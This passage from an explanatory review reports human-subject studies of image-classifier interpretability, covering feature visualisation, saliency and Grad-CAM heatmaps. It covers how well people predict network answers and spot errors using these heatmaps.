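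Features that were active in small, well-defined areas were easier to understand. Across the six networks, the rank correlation between this property and the click score was 0.91. Six networks are too few to support Colin and colleagues' other conclusion, that a network's performance on standard tasks is unrelated to how interpretable it is. The correlation between how well a network divided images into regions and how well the descriptions fit was −0.77, which is large but not statistically significant with so few networks.

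People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They were most confident about DINOv2, which ranked last for clicks and agreement and second to last for how well the descriptions fit. Someone who feels sure what a set of top images has in common may be wrong.

In this study, only the control experiment on ResNet-50 tested a convolutional network. Its results apply directly to the earlier work, since Borowski and colleagues and the 2023 study used the same kind of forced choice, mostly on convolutional networks. The ranking of the six transformers doesn't carry over to convolutional networks, and the finding about small active areas would first need to be tested on them. The tasks would be easy to transfer, because a convolutional channel already has an activation at each position. Colin and colleagues also cite their own earlier experiments on convolutional networks, in which testing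 single neurons hid differences between networks because superposition affects some networks more than others.

### Learning a classifier's rules from heatmaps

Occlusion maps and saliency maps explain a network's predictions, so the natural test is whether people who have studied the maps can predict the network's answers. In a 2021 study, Colin and colleagues gave 1,150 people three rounds of training and testing. In each round, participants studied five images, each with the network's prediction and a heatmap, then predicted the network's answers for seven new images. The new images had no heatmaps, because a heatmap can give away the predicted class.

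One group saw no heatmaps, and a control group saw maps of what stands out in the image, made without the network. The study used three pairs of classes:

- **Huskies and wolves.** The researchers had trained InceptionV1 on biased photographs, so that it relied on the background, such as snow or grass.
- **Leaves from two plant families.** Their overall shapes don't distinguish them, so people had to notice details such as the veins and edges.
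- **Kit foxes and red foxes.** ResNet-50 often confuses these two ImageNet classes, and half of the photographs were ones it had got wrong.

The table gives accuracy over the three rounds relative to the group without heatmaps, whose accuracy is set to 1. An asterisk marks a significant improvement. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
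|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Saliency (gradient) | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Control, made without the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The maps helped most with the biased classifier. In the last round, people who had studied occlusion maps predicted its answers 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people without heatmaps. This is probably because they needed only a location to work out the classifier's rule, which is obvious when the map marks the snow instead of the animal.

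No heatmap helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because a heatmap shows where to look but not what to look for. If it marks the ears of both kinds of fox, the viewer still doesn't know whether the network is using their shape, size or colour. To test this, they measured how similar the marked areas looked in the two classes. The maps helped less when the areas looked more alike, and the foxes' marked areas looked very similar with every method. The experiment has only one pair of classes of this kind, so it can't separate the effect of similarity from everything else that makes the foxes hard. But the explanation fits how the maps are made, since neither a gradient nor a drop in score describes the pattern the network found in a region.

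### Spotting a classifier's mistakes

A doctor or an engineer may care less about a network's rules than about whether its latest answer is right. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested this with 950 people in 19 small studies. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its heatmap, but not the name of the class, and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw four heatmaps of the same photograph, each for a different class, and chose the class they thought was correct and the one they thought the network had predicted. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Here are the results for Grad-CAM:

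| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Believed the prediction, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| Believed the prediction, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| Chose the correct class, birds | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Chose the correct class, ImageNet | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| Chose the class the network predicted, birds | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| Chose the class the network predicted, ImageNet | 48.0% | 35.6% |

With the birds, people believed wrong predictions almost as often as right ones. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias. However, the task had no group without heatmaps, so we can't tell whether the maps made people trust the network more.

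When the network misclassified a bird, people could still work out its prediction about half the time, but they found the correct class no more often than by guessing. This is what one would expect if a map accurately shows the evidence the network found for a class, because a network that makes a mistake has usually found some evidence for the wrong class.

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), 320 participants saw a photograph, the label that ResNet-34 gave it and the network's confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training photographs of the predicted class. One of the heatmaps came from a program that marks the most noticeable object in any photograph without using any information about the classifier. The network had labelled a third of the test images correctly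 and a third incorrectly, and the remaining third were adversarial examples.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the most important pixels | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Most noticeable object, ignoring the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

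The heatmaps made no significant difference on ImageNet, and one of them made people worse at judging dog breeds. The training photographs helped on ImageNet, where the photographs shown with a wrong label often look obviously different from the test image. They made people less accurate on the mixed set of dog images, probably because most people can't tell similar breeds apart, so a photograph of a similar breed makes a wrong label more convincing.

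Heatmaps look better when the results exclude adversarial examples and weight the other images by how common they are in ImageNet. On this measure, accepting every label above a fixed confidence level was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the label and confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and people who also saw a heatmap reached about 87 to 89%. But the map that ignores the classifier gave about the same improvement, so the heatmaps may have helped people look at the right object without helping them understand the network.

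For the dog breeds, people with heatmaps did worse than the fixed confidence level, even on ordinary photographs. People with the similar training photographs did slightly better than it, at 82.9% against 81.1%. In a follow-up on ImageNet, 11 machine-learning researchers also did better with training photographs than with Grad-CAM, at 76.7% against 68.0%. Expertise therefore doesn't seem to remove the heatmaps' disadvantage, although each group had only five or six people.

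The usual automatic scores don't predict which maps will help people. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, people's accuracy had a correlation of at most 0.22 with how well a heatmap located the object, and Kim and colleagues found no meaningful relationship either. Colin and colleagues used the RISE study's deletion test, and some of the maps that scored best were among the least useful to people. Researchers can also misjudge which maps will help. After a pilot study, Nguyen and colleagues left out plain gradient maps because they seemed too noisy to be useful, yet on the leaves these maps helped people as much as any other method.
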